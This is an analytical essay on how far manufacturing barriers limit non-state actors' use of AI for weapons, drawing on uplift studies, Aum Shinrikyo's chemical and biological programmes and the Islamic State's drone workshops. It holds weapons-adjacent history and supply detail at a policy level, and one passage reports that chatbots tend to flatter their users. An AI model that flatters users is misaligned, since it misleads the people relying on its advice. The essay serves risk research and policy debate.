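# How much manufacturing barriers limit what non-state actors do with AI

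## What a manufacturing barrier is and why it matters for AI

A manufacturing barrier is a lack of parts, equipment, skill, money, space, time or organisation that stops a person who knows what to make from making it reliably. States overcome these barriers with factories and budgets, but non-state actors usually have far fewer resources. Non-state actors here are people or groups outside government that use or plan violence, including lone attackers, cults, terrorist groups and insurgent armies. AI is relevant because chatbots now give technical advice that used to require a trained specialist, and AI software can run inside devices such as drones. Attackers must still obtain the parts and build something that works, and researchers disagree about how much this holds them back.

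Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a shortage of expertise has protected the public and that AI is ending that shortage. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he argued that unskilled attackers might gain the most. He doubts that attacks will come as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk that someone among millions of people will carry out a major one within a few years. A University of Virginia commentary, *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), restates his argument that people with the motive to do the worst things have mostly lacked the expertise and tacit knowledge to do them. Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice and hard to pass on in writing, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough.

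Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, takes the opposing view. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* points out that analysts have made the same prediction about one new biotechnology after another since the 1980s. In her reading of the historical programmes, the main obstacle was usually making things rather than getting access to technology. Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it from the paperwork. Production took five years. The gaps in knowledge closed only when the designers came to work beside the plant's staff, adapting the process to the site required three additional years of testing, and the result still differed from the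 original. The case is strong evidence that documents alone are not enough to transfer a production process to a new site. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Stepnogorsk staff had no AI tutor to question at every step.

Much of the disagreement over tacit knowledge is about how much of a skill can be conveyed in words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that language models can describe the elements that make a technical project succeed, and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

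### Four things an actor needs

An actor needs information, practical skill, materials and equipment, and some organisation to coordinate the work of making a working device. A text-based AI supplies the information directly and part of the skill. It can only describe the materials and equipment, and it can draft a plan for a team but can't supply the people.

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that AI helps people with information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI can provide and explain information relevant to biological and chemical weapons and help users find their errors. Some experts therefore argue that it makes developing these weapons somewhat easier than the internet alone does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models often performed at expert level or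 above. However, the tasks were in silico, meaning done on a computer, so participants did not have to make anything by hand.

Practical skill is harder to judge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study of workplace knowledge unrelated to weapons, reports that models can infer some of experts' know-how from their decisions and put it into words that help novices. That counts against any claim that tacit knowledge is by definition out of AI's reach. But the study concerns decisions, and a rule for making a decision is probably easier to put into words than a way of handling a tool. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can voice some tacit knowledge when they work side by side. She argues that this is harder for habits a skilled worker does not know he has, and for knowledge that a team holds jointly and loses when it breaks up. She adds that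 a beginner cannot tell when the AI's advice is wrong.

Most non-state actors get their materials and equipment from commercial supply, meaning finished goods and parts sold on the open market for civilian use. Many of these goods are dual-use (they have both civilian and military or harmful uses), so a government can't simply ban them without hurting farmers, hobbyists and hospitals. If a good becomes unavailable, an actor may try substitution, replacing it with another good, another source or its own production. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls slow covert programmes even when they fail to stop them, because equipment from scattered sources may not fit together and each mismatch requires more experimentation. An analysis from the University of Cambridge describes the move into the physical world as a "significant pinch point". The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard,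 likewise treats AI models, biological data and manufacturing as separate layers that are each useful on their own but create the risk in combination.

Organisation gets the least attention of the four. Somebody has to divide the work, pay for it, keep it secret and make each stage fit the next. Secrecy makes the other tasks harder. Ouagrham-Gormley observes that covert programmes tend to adopt structures that hinder learning, because people who are not allowed to talk to one another cannot pick up one another's skills. AI systems that plan and troubleshoot over weeks, the kind Amodei has in mind, might take over some of the coordination, but they would not make the members of a cell trust each other.

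### AI as an adviser and AI as a component

AI can act as an adviser, supplying knowledge that the builder of a device lacks. It can also be a component, software inside the device that helps it navigate, recognise objects or coordinate with other machines. A component makes up for a lack of skilled operators, such as trained drone pilots, but it is useful only to an actor who already has machines able to run it. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a component that works in one machine can soon work in every compatible machine the actor owns, without giving the actor more machines.

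The war in Ukraine offers the clearest public evidence on components. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that most drones there still have a remote human pilot and that outsiders can detect their manufacture and deployment, but it expects autonomy to be much harder to verify. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a report that Ukrainian forces had used AI software for much of a year to let groups of drones coordinate strikes with limited human oversight, the first known routine use of such technology in combat. A researcher at RUSI, a British defence institute, cautioned that these operations fall short of what many would call a swarm, in which hundreds of drones move together. The paper describes the spread of this technology to other actors as the most concrete way AI could increase the damage they can do. However, Ukraine is a state with an arms industry and foreign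 backing, so its experience shows what the software adds when drones are in steady supply, not what it would add for a group that struggles to get them.

### One device, many devices, and who is making them

Scale is the number of working devices or attacks an actor can sustain over a period. Sustaining that output requires different things from making one device once. A hobbyist can restore a single motorcycle with patience and a few lucky finds, but a workshop that delivers ten a week needs a steady supply of parts, consistent quality, and staff who can carry on when the founder is ill.

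A manufacturing barrier may stop a workshop that needs many working products but not a hobbyist who needs only one. Suppose a product takes five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A hobbyist who wants one working product will need about three attempts on average, which is tedious but feasible. A workshop that wants a hundred will need about three hundred attempts, along with the parts, labour and storage for them, and that many attempts are much harder to hide.

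How much protection a manufacturing barrier gives depends on the weapon. Where harm grows with the number of devices, as with small drones, limiting how many a group can make also limits the harm. Amodei worries most about biology because a single success there might be enough. Ouagrham-Gormley counters that a biological agent has to go through several more stages, including scale-up, before it becomes a weapon.

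How much a manufacturing barrier matters also depends on the actor. A lone attacker must do all the work himself, with little money and often only one chance, but he has no accomplice who might inform on him. A wealthy cult can buy equipment and recruit graduates and still fall short, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Japan in the 1990s. An insurgent army that holds territory can run workshops, test in the open, and apply the lessons of one week's failures the next week. The Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025) calls money the most critical resource for terrorist innovation but says it does not guarantee expertise. Al-Qaeda recruited scientists and built laboratories in its long pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not succeed.

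By contrast, the same report found that terrorists in Europe had not adopted drones for attacks as of August 2025, despite years of official warnings and falling prices. The reasons it gives include cost, effective policing, and a threat made up mostly of lone actors and small cells, which lack the structure to sustain long development. Groups in permissive territory have more freedom to experiment, but often less need to, because they have ordinary weapons. Some researchers describe a technology adoption curve, in which armed groups first fail with a new consumer technology and later become good at using it. If they are right, early failures do little to predict how an organisation will perform if it survives long enough to keep practising, though they are a better guide to an individual who cannot.

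AI advice probably helps in different ways in each case. A lone attacker may use it in place of a knowledgeable colleague, while an army with its own engineers might care more about the component than the advice. The Cambridge analysis similarly says that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work, what the actor can already do, and "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in outside knowledge and use it.

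### Uplift and its comparison group

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it, and the baseline is usually internet access alone. A beginner can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers compare a group that has AI with one that doesn't. In a randomised controlled trial, people are given AI access at random, so the groups are otherwise alike on average.

Suppose sixty beginners each have an afternoon to repair a lawnmower engine that won't start. All of them have tools. Twenty have nothing else, twenty also have the internet, and twenty have both the internet and an AI chatbot. Two, eight and twelve of them succeed, respectively. The risk ratio is one group's success rate divided by another's, and 1 means no difference. The AI group's risk ratio is 1.5 compared with the internet group (60% divided by 40%) and 6 compared with the group that has only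 tools (60% divided by 10%). The size of the effect therefore depends on the comparison group. For misuse, the internet group is normally the right comparison, because an attacker already has the internet.

Even the 1.5 is uncertain. With twenty people in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9, so the result is consistent with the AI slightly lowering the success rate or nearly tripling it. And if the organisers had set a written quiz about engines instead of a repair, they would have measured knowledge rather than practical ability. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes this distinction between knowledge-based uplift and "real uplift", a gain in what an unskilled person can do in an actual laboratory.

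Published work does not use the word "uplift" consistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a RAND paper counts any improvement in human performance from AI access as uplift, the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, means the change from one model version to the next. The paper also warns that people in the comparison group may secretly use AI, which can make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

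### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Case histories show how a project went wrong, often in detail that statistics leave out. But there are few of them, and they come disproportionately from plots that ended in an attack, an arrest or a defector's account. A man who gives up in his garage after three months leaves no record, and missing failures like his make barriers look weaker than they were. Capabilities that groups have hidden make barriers look stronger.

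The rarity of biological attacks is also hard to interpret, because an attack requires both motive and ability. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare; the deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Lack of skill cannot explain why people who have the skill don't carry out attacks. But this does not address Amodei's concern, which is about people who have the motive but no doctorate.

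Conflict data, such as counts of attacks or of drones in use, offer larger numbers and can show how scale changes over time. But warring parties hide some facts and exaggerate others, and supply, money, tactics and defences tend to change together. The Council of Europe acknowledges that it is very difficult to prove a counter-terrorism measure prevented a course of action.

Trials give the best evidence of cause and effect, and their results include failed attempts. But they differ from real attacks because volunteers without violent intent do harmless tasks for a limited time. Newer models may also have overtaken the one tested before the results are published. A researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles. A trial in a working laboratory also gives participants the equipment and a safe place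 to use it. It can test whether AI makes up for missing skill, but it leaves out much of what an attacker would have to find, pay for and conceal.

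## The 1990s: Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and still fell short

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that spent the first half of the 1990s trying to make biological and chemical weapons. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory trial, its members had to find, pay for and hide everything they used. As far as anyone can tell, their biological weapons harmed no one. Their chemical weapons killed about twenty people in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

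Most of what outsiders know about the inner workings of these programmes comes from former members. In 2008 Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing them with a team from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. According to Fox News' *Study*, the Japanese authorities gave the team rare access to senior members in a Tokyo prison. Some interviewees were on death row. The team published its findings in 2011. The second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added analysis of the cult's difficulties, again drawing on insiders' accounts.

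Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks nobody had previously questioned the imprisoned cult members in any detail about the biological programme. Bleek explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused the casualties. So the main source on the biological work is what prisoners remembered some fifteen years later, and they may have had reasons to play down their own part. Danzig's team admits to gaps and uncertainties even with hindsight. Some gaps will probably remain, because Japan executed the cult's leader and twelve other members, including its lead biologist and its lead chemist, in July 2018.

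### Money, recruits and legal cover

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, practised acupuncture and massage and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. Bleek puts the membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, when the group controlled some two dozen properties and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. The cult claimed 50,000 followers worldwide.

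Its wealth grew even faster. Japanese police valued the group at about ¥430 million in 1989 and ¥100 billion (roughly a billion dollars at the time) in 1995, a more than two-hundredfold increase, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow*. New members handed over everything they owned. The group also earned money from electronics businesses and restaurants, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*.

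Aum also recruited top students in technical and scientific fields, including chemists, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological programme, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

Aum also benefited from Japanese law. In August 1989 it gained religious corporation status, which brought tax advantages and some protection from state interference, as Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) note in the first edition of the CNAS study. When police later had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons, they could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas, according to a newspaper column by David Ignatius reproduced in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011).

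Aum turned to violence gradually. A follower drowned by accident during a ritual in late 1988, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. Some months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won very few votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation probably led Asahara to change his doctrine. He had taught that his followers would survive a coming apocalypse, and now he wanted them to start it.

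About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle did the killing and ran the weapons work. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for.

### Six years of biological work and no known victims

After the election defeat, Asahara ordered his followers to make their first biological weapon, and within months they were using what they had made. They targeted two American naval bases, an international airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks. Danzig's team estimated from members' accounts that the cult had produced about 450 metric tons of liquid. One follower fell into a vat of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of the disease. The cult produced the liquid on an industrial scale, but there is no evidence that any of it worked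 as a weapon.

In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on that land, but the leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming. They stopped the programme for that reason rather than a scientific one, and dismantled both their chemical and their biological sites.

The group resumed its biological work in 1992 with a different agent. In 1993 it made 10 to 20 metric tons of material and released it in Tokyo, again with no known human victims. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and stayed well. Neighbours complained about the smell at one site, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The group also tried its 1990 agent again, without success.

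Asahara concluded from all this that American officials had deliberately exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Ouagrham-Gormley puts the cost of the biological programme at about $10 million over six years. If that figure and the police estimate of the cult's wealth are both roughly right, Aum spent about a hundredth of its peak wealth on biology, so its wealth is a poor measure of its effort on biology. Among other projects, Aum's leaders bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, sent members to an archive in Serbia to look for notes on earthquake machines, and acquired a military helicopter and the means to make their own rifles. Bleek describes the leaders as having short attention spans and little patience for technical problems throughout.

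### The attacks of 1994 and 1995

Aum pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones, then increasingly in place of them. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential district of Matsumoto. They were targeting judges hearing a business lawsuit involving the cult. The judges all survived, but the attack killed seven people nearby and harmed more than 500. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour, partly to disrupt a police investigation. Thirteen people died. Ignatius puts the number of injured at 6,252, though other counts are far lower. Later death tolls of eight for Matsumoto and fourteen for Tokyo include victims who died years afterwards.

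Police raided the cult's properties across Japan within two days of the subway attack. They found a chemical plant hidden behind the front of a shrine. Aum's own engineers had designed and built it to help Asahara bring about the end of the world, but the group fell far short of that aim, carrying out two large attacks in nine months. Danzig and colleagues found that the group made substantial amounts of chemical agent on a laboratory scale but never achieved factory output.

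Danzig's team judged that the chemical programme was more capable than it appeared from the subway attack. Because the raids ended the programme, it is hard to say how much more harm it might have done.

### Why the chemists got further than the biologists

The contrast between Aum's chemical programme, which killed people, and its biological programme, which did not, is probably the most useful evidence in the case. Both programmes had the same leader, funding and secrecy, so neither a shortage of money nor a strange ideology can by itself explain the difference.

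Danzig's explanation, given at the launch of the study, was that biological work requires a "hands-on feel" that people get in a laboratory, while chemical work is familiar to a properly trained chemist (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Endo had studied viruses, but the weapons he was supposed to make belonged to a different branch of biology in which he had little practice. Bleek makes the same point in terms of tacit knowledge. An outside analyst who looked only at degrees would have counted Endo as a qualified life scientist.

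Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum had enough money, information and materials but lacked hands-on skill among the people it trusted. They expect chemical weapons to be more accessible than biological ones for other groups too, and offer a rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum was much slower. It was already building chemical facilities in the autumn of 1990, but its first fatal sarin attack came almost four years later. The rule presumably describes people who already have the right experience and can work undisturbed, which Aum's members often couldn't do.

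The comparison has weak points. The chemical programme's successes came later, after the group had made many mistakes, so its staff may have benefited from experience as well as training. The CNAS team itself calls the reasons for the difference complex. Endo was also only one specialist, and the biological work might have gone further under another, although Bleek doubts that it would have gone far enough. He calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that the group faced several obstacles and would still have been blocked by others after overcoming one.

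### Secrecy, flattery and persistence

Aum's inner circle did the key work itself, which kept the programmes secret for years but limited them to the skills that group happened to have. The cult had thousands of members and was good at recruiting graduates, so it may well have had better-qualified people outside that group, but asking them for help would have meant telling them what the work was for. Danzig's team expects other groups to face the same choice between secrecy and expertise.

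Asahara could start a weapons programme on his own authority and fund it lavishly. But he also gave power to people with poor judgement, who exaggerated their progress to please him. The group isolated or killed dissenters, so few members can have been eager to report that a favourite project did not work. The same leaders also did menial jobs, including driving the trucks.

Aum's fear of the police disrupted its weapons programmes more than police action did. The study describes the official pursuit of Aum as "remarkably lax", yet occasional enforcement, or just the expectation of it, led the cult to shelve its programmes several times. For example, the 1990 arrests in a land fraud case set back two weapons programmes that the investigators did not know existed.

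The group kept going despite repeated accidents in both programmes. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which one chamber after another is empty until one "turns out to be loaded". His team therefore treats a failed attempt as a warning that a later one might succeed, and Bleek agrees.

That warning fits Aum as an organisation better than it fits the biological programme. The biological attempts in 1990 and 1993 all failed, with no sign that the group had come any closer. Aum became more dangerous by switching to a field its people were better trained in. An organisation that can switch like this is still a threat, but Aum's record is weak evidence about whether persistence alone would ever have produced a biological weapon.

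### What the failure proves about other groups

People who worry about this kind of terrorism and people who think the worry overblown both cite Aum, as a survey of the literature, *CBRN Annotated Bib*, observed. (The initials stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

William Rosenau, a terrorism researcher, argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that because a group with impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation could not make a biological weapon that caused mass casualties, the requirements must be considerably higher than many people had claimed. Most other groups will also fail if one this rich did.

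Peter Bergen, who has written about al-Qaeda for decades, extends this to other groups in West Point's journal CTC Sentinel (2026). Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007. A CIA officer who worked against the network told Bergen that people were killed by the blasts, not the chemical. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed more people than live in New York City, but its chemical weapons were not much better. Al-Qaeda's own failed pursuit of such weapons included a biological project in Afghanistan, which *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes as "mildly serious" and poorly carried out.

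Bergen also points out that killing with ordinary weapons is much easier. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the 2001 anthrax letters killed. The FBI concluded that a government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories had sent those letters.

Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation reads the Japanese case very differently. In Security Debrief's *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011), he argues that Aum missed several chances to do far more damage because of luck and its own strange internal dynamics, so a saner group might not miss them. Bleek partly agrees. He thinks the cult's struggles had as much to do with bungling as with the inherent difficulty of the work, and that future groups may be less inept. Despite its failures, Aum killed people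 with a weapon that many experts thought only states could make.

Aum's failure is weak evidence about how often similar groups would fail. Suppose every such group has the same chance p of building a biological weapon that works. A single group then fails with probability 1 − p, which is at least 5% for any p up to 95%, so by the usual statistical standard Aum's failure rules out only success rates above 95%. If al-Qaeda counts as a second independent failure, the ceiling falls to about 78%. Even ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a success rate of one in four. Aum's repeated failures add little evidence because the same few people were behind all of them.

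Bleek counts the anthrax letters and Aum as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind, but the letters are also weak evidence of what outsiders can do, because they were the work of a professional with a government laboratory behind him. There are more chemical cases, but they involve a different skill. In some of them, the group was also fighting a war and had ordinary explosives to use, so it may never have tried as hard as Aum did.

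Generalising from Aum therefore depends on whether the reasons for its failure would recur. Rosenau suggests, in an argument Bucci does not answer, that cults may be the groups least suited to this work, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. If the beliefs that make people want to kill on a huge scale also make them poor at managing research, other groups with the same motive would tend to share Aum's dysfunction. Secrecy and fear of the police are likely to recur too, since any covert group has to live with them.

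A link between motive and isolation has some support. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because they depend on that population for recruits and legitimacy. Aum had cut itself off from ordinary society and had no such reason. But this link is a tendency, and a competent group with the same aims would be an exception. Aum's case does not show how rare such exceptions are.

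In appealing to luck, Bucci also leaves out Aum's good luck. The police were slow, the law had a gap, and the cult's religious status discouraged officials from looking closely. A better-run group today might still not get five years of near-freedom in a rich country. Discounting only Aum's bad luck makes a future group like it look more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

### Whether AI would have made a difference

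*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes Aum as its example of a group that could achieve "far more devastating results" with AI, because a model could guide its members through each stage of the work. Although sceptical about the past, Bergen also thinks that AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups. He adds that terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university and engineering was the most popular subject. But a university education may not be enough, since Endo's degree in a neighbouring field did not give him the skill he needed.

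If Danzig and colleagues are right that a lack of information did not hold Aum back, more information would not have removed the main obstacle. But their finding comes from a programme whose members did not know what they were doing wrong, and such people may underestimate how much good advice would have helped. Brent and McKelvey, who think AI models can put much practical skill into words, base part of their case on a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. The example supports their argument about explosives. The best-known man of that description, Anders Behring Breivik, also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek found no evidence that he ever obtained any.

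An AI adviser might have helped Aum most with secrecy. Its leaders could not consult a better-qualified biologist without letting another person in on the plot, but they could have put questions to a chatbot running on their own computers. The chatbot would also have been under no pressure to flatter Asahara's favourites, although chatbots tend to flatter their users. Endo would still have had to learn the laboratory work by doing it, and to stop each time his leaders thought the police were coming.

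## 2014 to 2018: the Islamic State built a drone force from consumer goods

The cult Aum Shinrikyo also tested two remote-controlled helicopters as weapons in 1994, and both crashed, according to *Drone imagery in Islamic State propaganda* (Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage, 2020). About twenty years later the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was routinely using armed drones. Most were converted from quadcopters, the small four-rotor aircraft that hobbyists use for aerial photographs.

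*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) gives the fullest public account of how the group built its drone force. Rassler, a researcher at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, worked from court records, captured documents and interviews with weapons investigators.

### The surge of 2017

The Islamic State's drone campaign surprised the forces fighting it, but the group had probably been preparing for at least a year. Forms its fighters filled in during 2015 already had a checkbox for bombing missions. In October 2016, explosives hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it, the first deaths the group caused this way. By the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul in northern Iraq, the group was carrying out from 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. But in September 2017, there were only seven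 reported sightings of its drones.

Rassler found that the drones had a large tactical effect but killed few people. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, called them the most daunting problem of 2016. He recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew within 24 hours, twelve of them overhead at once, and said the Iraqi offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt". The United States controlled the skies above, but at first troops on the ground could respond only with small arms. Military officials believed that the bombing had killed only somewhat more than a dozen people in all. Rassler writes of dozens of injuries, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was treating at least ten drone casualties a day.

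Researchers disagree about how much the drones mattered militarily. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage think the drones had limited military value and that the group mainly wanted to show it could operate in the air. States control airspace, so the footage supported the group's claim to be a state. Waters (2018), a former infantry officer who logged the attacks the group publicised, rates the drones' military value higher. He argues in *Killer toys* that even a very small weapon can do great damage if it arrives at the right place and time. His main example is an attack in October 2017 in which two small drones destroyed a large store of Syrian government ammunition in the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor. General Thomas's account supports Waters on the short-term effect. But Iraqi forces still took Mosul, so the drones at most delayed the group's defeat there.

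All the counts are rough. Waters found published images or video of a little over 200 attacks in all of 2017, a total that even 60 attacks a month would exceed within four months. But the Islamic State left out its failures, and presumably did not film or publish all its successes. A soldier near Raqqa told French journalists in June 2017 that drones attacked his side's positions 15 or 16 times a day, which would be at least 450 attacks a month on one front, several times Rassler's figure for both countries. Rassler's monthly figure is better read as an order of magnitude than as a count, because he cites two articles from February 2017 for it, one of them by Waters.

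The September figure counts sightings rather than attacks, and only those that US-backed fighters reported (Hennigan, 2017, *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*). The Syrian army, which the United States did not back, was fighting the group on another front. A fairer comparison is with January 2017, when the American-led coalition was seeing about one drone a day. On that measure, activity fell by roughly three quarters between January and September, and by more from the spring peak. The decline was real, but comparing 100 with seven makes it look better measured than it was.

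### Captured factories and printed forms

Holding territory gave the group space, factories, machinery and stocks of weapons that it could seize instead of buying. It could also work in the open, which Aum never could. Conflict Armament Research examines weapons recovered in war zones and traces their origins. Its *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) describes the group's production system as one of the most sophisticated that any non-state group had established for making improvised weapons. The organisation's investigators visited workshops in Mosul in late 2016 and found that a central authority set precise specifications, divided the work among many sites and required regular reports on each site's output and quality. Dedicated inspectors approved the finished weapons.

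Those findings concern rockets and mortars, but Rassler infers that the group ran its drones in a similar way, and captured paperwork supports his inference. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal documents from Mosul about the programme. One is a four-page form from a brigade under the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development, with checklists for before and after each flight and space for comments on how it went. Fighters in two Iraqi provinces had filled out copies.

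Using a form like this helps distinguish a workshop from a hobbyist. People who never met a pilot can learn from his mistakes, and the work can continue after he dies. The form also makes bad news a little harder to hide than it was in Aum, although two completed forms are not enough to tell how honestly the pilots filled them in.

*The Islamic State's Drone Innovation* (Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) likewise describes a "highly centralised drone program" with established structures for training, acquisition and modification. Waters's images suggest that central control had limits, even though the leadership could send the same form to every province. Workshops in Mosul, a large industrial city, made standardised products. Smaller workshops seem to have done the work in Raqqa, and some of what fighters used outside Mosul looked to be of questionable quality. Waters suspects that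 local supply was part of the reason.

The group also found expertise more easily than Aum did. Its drone staff came from several countries, and it asked sympathetic engineers and scientists online for technical help, so an AI adviser would probably have added little. Software to replace pilots might have added more, since Rassler knew of no case by mid-2018 in which the group had flown a drone without a human controller.

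### Why the group needed both shops and workshops

As early as 2013, an Islamic State ideologue called for the group to set up its own factories and free itself from arms dealers, according to HSToday. The group did set up factories, but Conflict Armament Research found that it still relied heavily on fresh supplies from outside its territory until at least 2016. Some of its weapons contained goods that factories in Europe and Asia had made as little as six months earlier.

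The group also built some aircraft of its own, mostly small fixed-wing planes, but Waters concluded that all the drones in the bombing footage were hovering models, which the group bought. Its more ambitious projects seem to have failed. From at least 2015, its technicians tried to develop a much larger and faster drone. Clearance teams found an engine in Mosul in 2017, but its condition suggested that someone had tried and failed to start it, and Conflict Armament Research has found no evidence that such an aircraft flew. The group also tried to develop an automated system for tracking aircraft, but there is no evidence that it finished, and some of the firms it had hired became suspicious and ended their contracts early.

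These failures are probably the best evidence in this case that manufacturing barriers are real. An organisation with captured factories, money, foreign specialists and quality inspectors could adapt a finished quadcopter, but apparently could not develop a more complex aircraft from scratch. Each quadcopter it bought contained years of a manufacturer's work on flight control and reliability, at a consistent quality and a consumer price. But airstrikes and the loss of Mosul may instead have ended the projects before they were ready.

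Consumer drones were on sale almost everywhere, but almost nobody else used them as the Islamic State did, so access to drones cannot by itself explain the scale of its drone force. In October 2017 Mexican authorities arrested four men who had one armed drone, and the terrorists in Europe whom the Council of Europe studied had not used any drones in attacks. This is probably partly because small groups in hiding have nowhere to set up workshops and train pilots. Stratfor's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017), written before the surge peaked, predicted that the technique would be hard to replicate outside the Islamic State's core territory.

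Restricting the supply of drones reduces the number a group can field only if supply is what limits it at the time. Suppose buyers deliver 40 drones a month and the workshops can prepare 60. The group fields 40, and a bigger workshop would not raise that number. Cutting deliveries to 20 would halve it. But if airstrikes had already reduced the workshops' capacity to 15, the same cut would make no difference, because the group could prepare only 15 drones either way. In practice the effect would be slower and less exact, since a group can store drones, repair them and fly the same one many times.

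Armed groups can get drone technology from states as well as from shops. *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East*, published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, compared the Islamic State with Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and the Kurdistan Workers' Party. It found no single route of development, which is hard to reconcile with a simple technology adoption curve. Hezbollah, for example, is believed to have got most of its drone technology from Iran. The Islamic State case is therefore most informative about groups that hold territory but have no state to supply them.

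### What the recovered drones revealed about supply

Rassler reports that the group bought from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Court records show that nine of them, in the United States and Canada, sold parts and related equipment in 2014 and 2015 to a network run by two Bangladeshi brothers. Those goods were probably meant for a project to counter the drones that the United States and others were flying over the group's territory. Only the other seven companies are known to have sold complete quadcopters, the kind of aircraft used for the bombing. Conflict Armament Research identified those seven by tracing nine drones that its investigators had found in the field.

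Sixteen is also a minimum. Rassler thinks the group must have had other supply channels, because the known purchases are too few to account for the number of flights. Financial records from Mosul show the group spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. This was far less than the $700 million the Pentagon put into an emergency programme against small drones, though that programme was also meant to counter other adversaries.

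By 2020 Conflict Armament Research had documented 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces recovered from the Islamic State, and it had traced seven of them to independent distributors in five countries. One of those countries was not among those Rassler had listed two years earlier, so either the investigators had revised their results or the two samples differ. The investigators traced some of the seven to the next buyer, but how the drones then reached the group "remains unclear". One had left its distributor in a consignment of 150, and the retailer that received them had kept no record of its customers.

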